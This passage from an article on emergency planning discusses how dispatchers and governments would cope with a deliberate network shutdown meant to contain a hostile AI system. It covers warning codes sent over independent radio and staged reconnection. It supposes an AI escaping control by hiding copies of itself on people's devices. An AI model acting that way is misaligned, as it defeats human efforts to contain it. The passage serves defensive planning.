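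Responders need warning before a network shutdown. Even 15 minutes would let a dispatch centre print its open calls, bring in staff and move ambulances to agreed meeting points. But keeping the shutdown order secret would give an adversarial AI system less time to react, so officials may not want to announce it over the networks they are about to cut. They could agree a short code in advance and send it over a radio system that does not depend on those networks. Staff would have to know that the code meant a real shutdown, and a second person should confirm it by another route because a false message would be dangerous.

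Finally, someone has to decide when it is safe to reconnect. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original problem. A hostile AI system might have left hidden copies of itself on people's devices. He suggests that if authorities began the shutdown by cutting power, they might disable the networks before restoring it. Dispatchers would then have lights and working computers but no calls, possibly for days, whereas in most blackouts phone service returns soon after the electricity.

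How long to keep networks disconnected is a political choice as well as a technical one. The people checking for hidden copies of the AI will want more time, while a hospital short of oxygen will want to phone its suppliers that day. Governments could agree in advance to reconnect emergency calls first, through equipment that has never run the suspect AI, and leave the rest disconnected while the search continues. They would have to buy and test that equipment before an emergency.
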